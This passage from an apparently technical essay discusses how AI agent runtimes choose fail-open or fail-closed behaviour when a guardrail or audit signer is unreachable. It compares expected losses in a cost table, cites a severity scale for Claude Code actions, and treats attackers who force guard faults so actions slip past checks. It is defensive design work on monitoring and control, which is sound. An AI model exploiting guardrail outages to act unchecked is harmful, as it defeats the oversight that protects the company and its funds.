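L and C differ between actions, so a single fail mode for a whole agent will be wrong for some actions. Tracekit, a system for auditing agents that Shaw describes, gives each class of tool its own fail mode. If the component that signs its records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks tools in a closed class. Tools in an open class still run, and the signer later writes a signed gap record, a form of gap marker. Tracekit's scheme handles a fault in record-keeping, but a runtime could apply the same scheme to a guardrail that returns no verdict.

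Oathpost sets the fail mode for each role an agent acts under. A role can make the organisation's default stricter but can't loosen it. An invoice agent would therefore have the same fail mode for saving a draft and for sending money, unless the company split those tasks between roles.

The cost comparison is one way to assign the classes. The table uses invented costs, the earlier figures of 8.7% and 0.1%, and the 9% chance of a violation when an attacker forces faults on one call in 10,000. Each cell gives the lower-cost choice and the expected loss from letting the action through.

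| Action | Cost of stopping | Loss from a violation | Guard verdict | Random fault | Fault with an attacker about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft report | $5 | $20 | $1.74: let through | $0.02: let through | $1.84: let through |
| Pay $500 to a new account | $20 | $500 | $43: stop | $0.50: let through | $46: stop |
| Pay $50,000 to a new account | $20 | $50,000 | $4,342: stop | $50: stop | $4,590: stop |
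| Warn the bank about a fraud | $5,000 | $100 | $9: let through | $0.10: let through | $9: let through |

Reversibility matters because it lowers L to whatever it takes to undo the action. The size of the harm also matters, since a $5 payment to a stranger is irreversible but hardly justifies stopping a night's work. Anthropic combined the two in a scale for grading Claude Code sessions. It runs from 0, for a reversible action in the user's own workspace, through 7, for harm such as deleting rows from a production database, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, the classifier never gives approval, even if the user asks for it.

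Classifying calls by tool alone is too coarse, because the same payment tool can send $5 to a supplier of ten years or $50,000 to an account first seen yesterday. For payments, the runtime should also consider the amount and the recipient's history. It should get that history from the company's records, because an attacker may have influenced the model's description of it. A tool that nobody has classified should fail closed, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's default of refusing access.

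Time pressure raises C, so the best response can change while an action waits. Suppose a guard fault holds up a $50,000 payment. The runtime can keep retrying the guardrail until the payment is due. If the guardrail is still down then, the company has to compare the late fee with the expected loss from paying without the check. If the fault is random, the expected loss is $50, so the runtime should keep holding the payment if the fee is $40. A $200 fee would justify paying, but only if the company is confident that nobody caused the fault, because the expected loss is $4,590 if an attacker is present.
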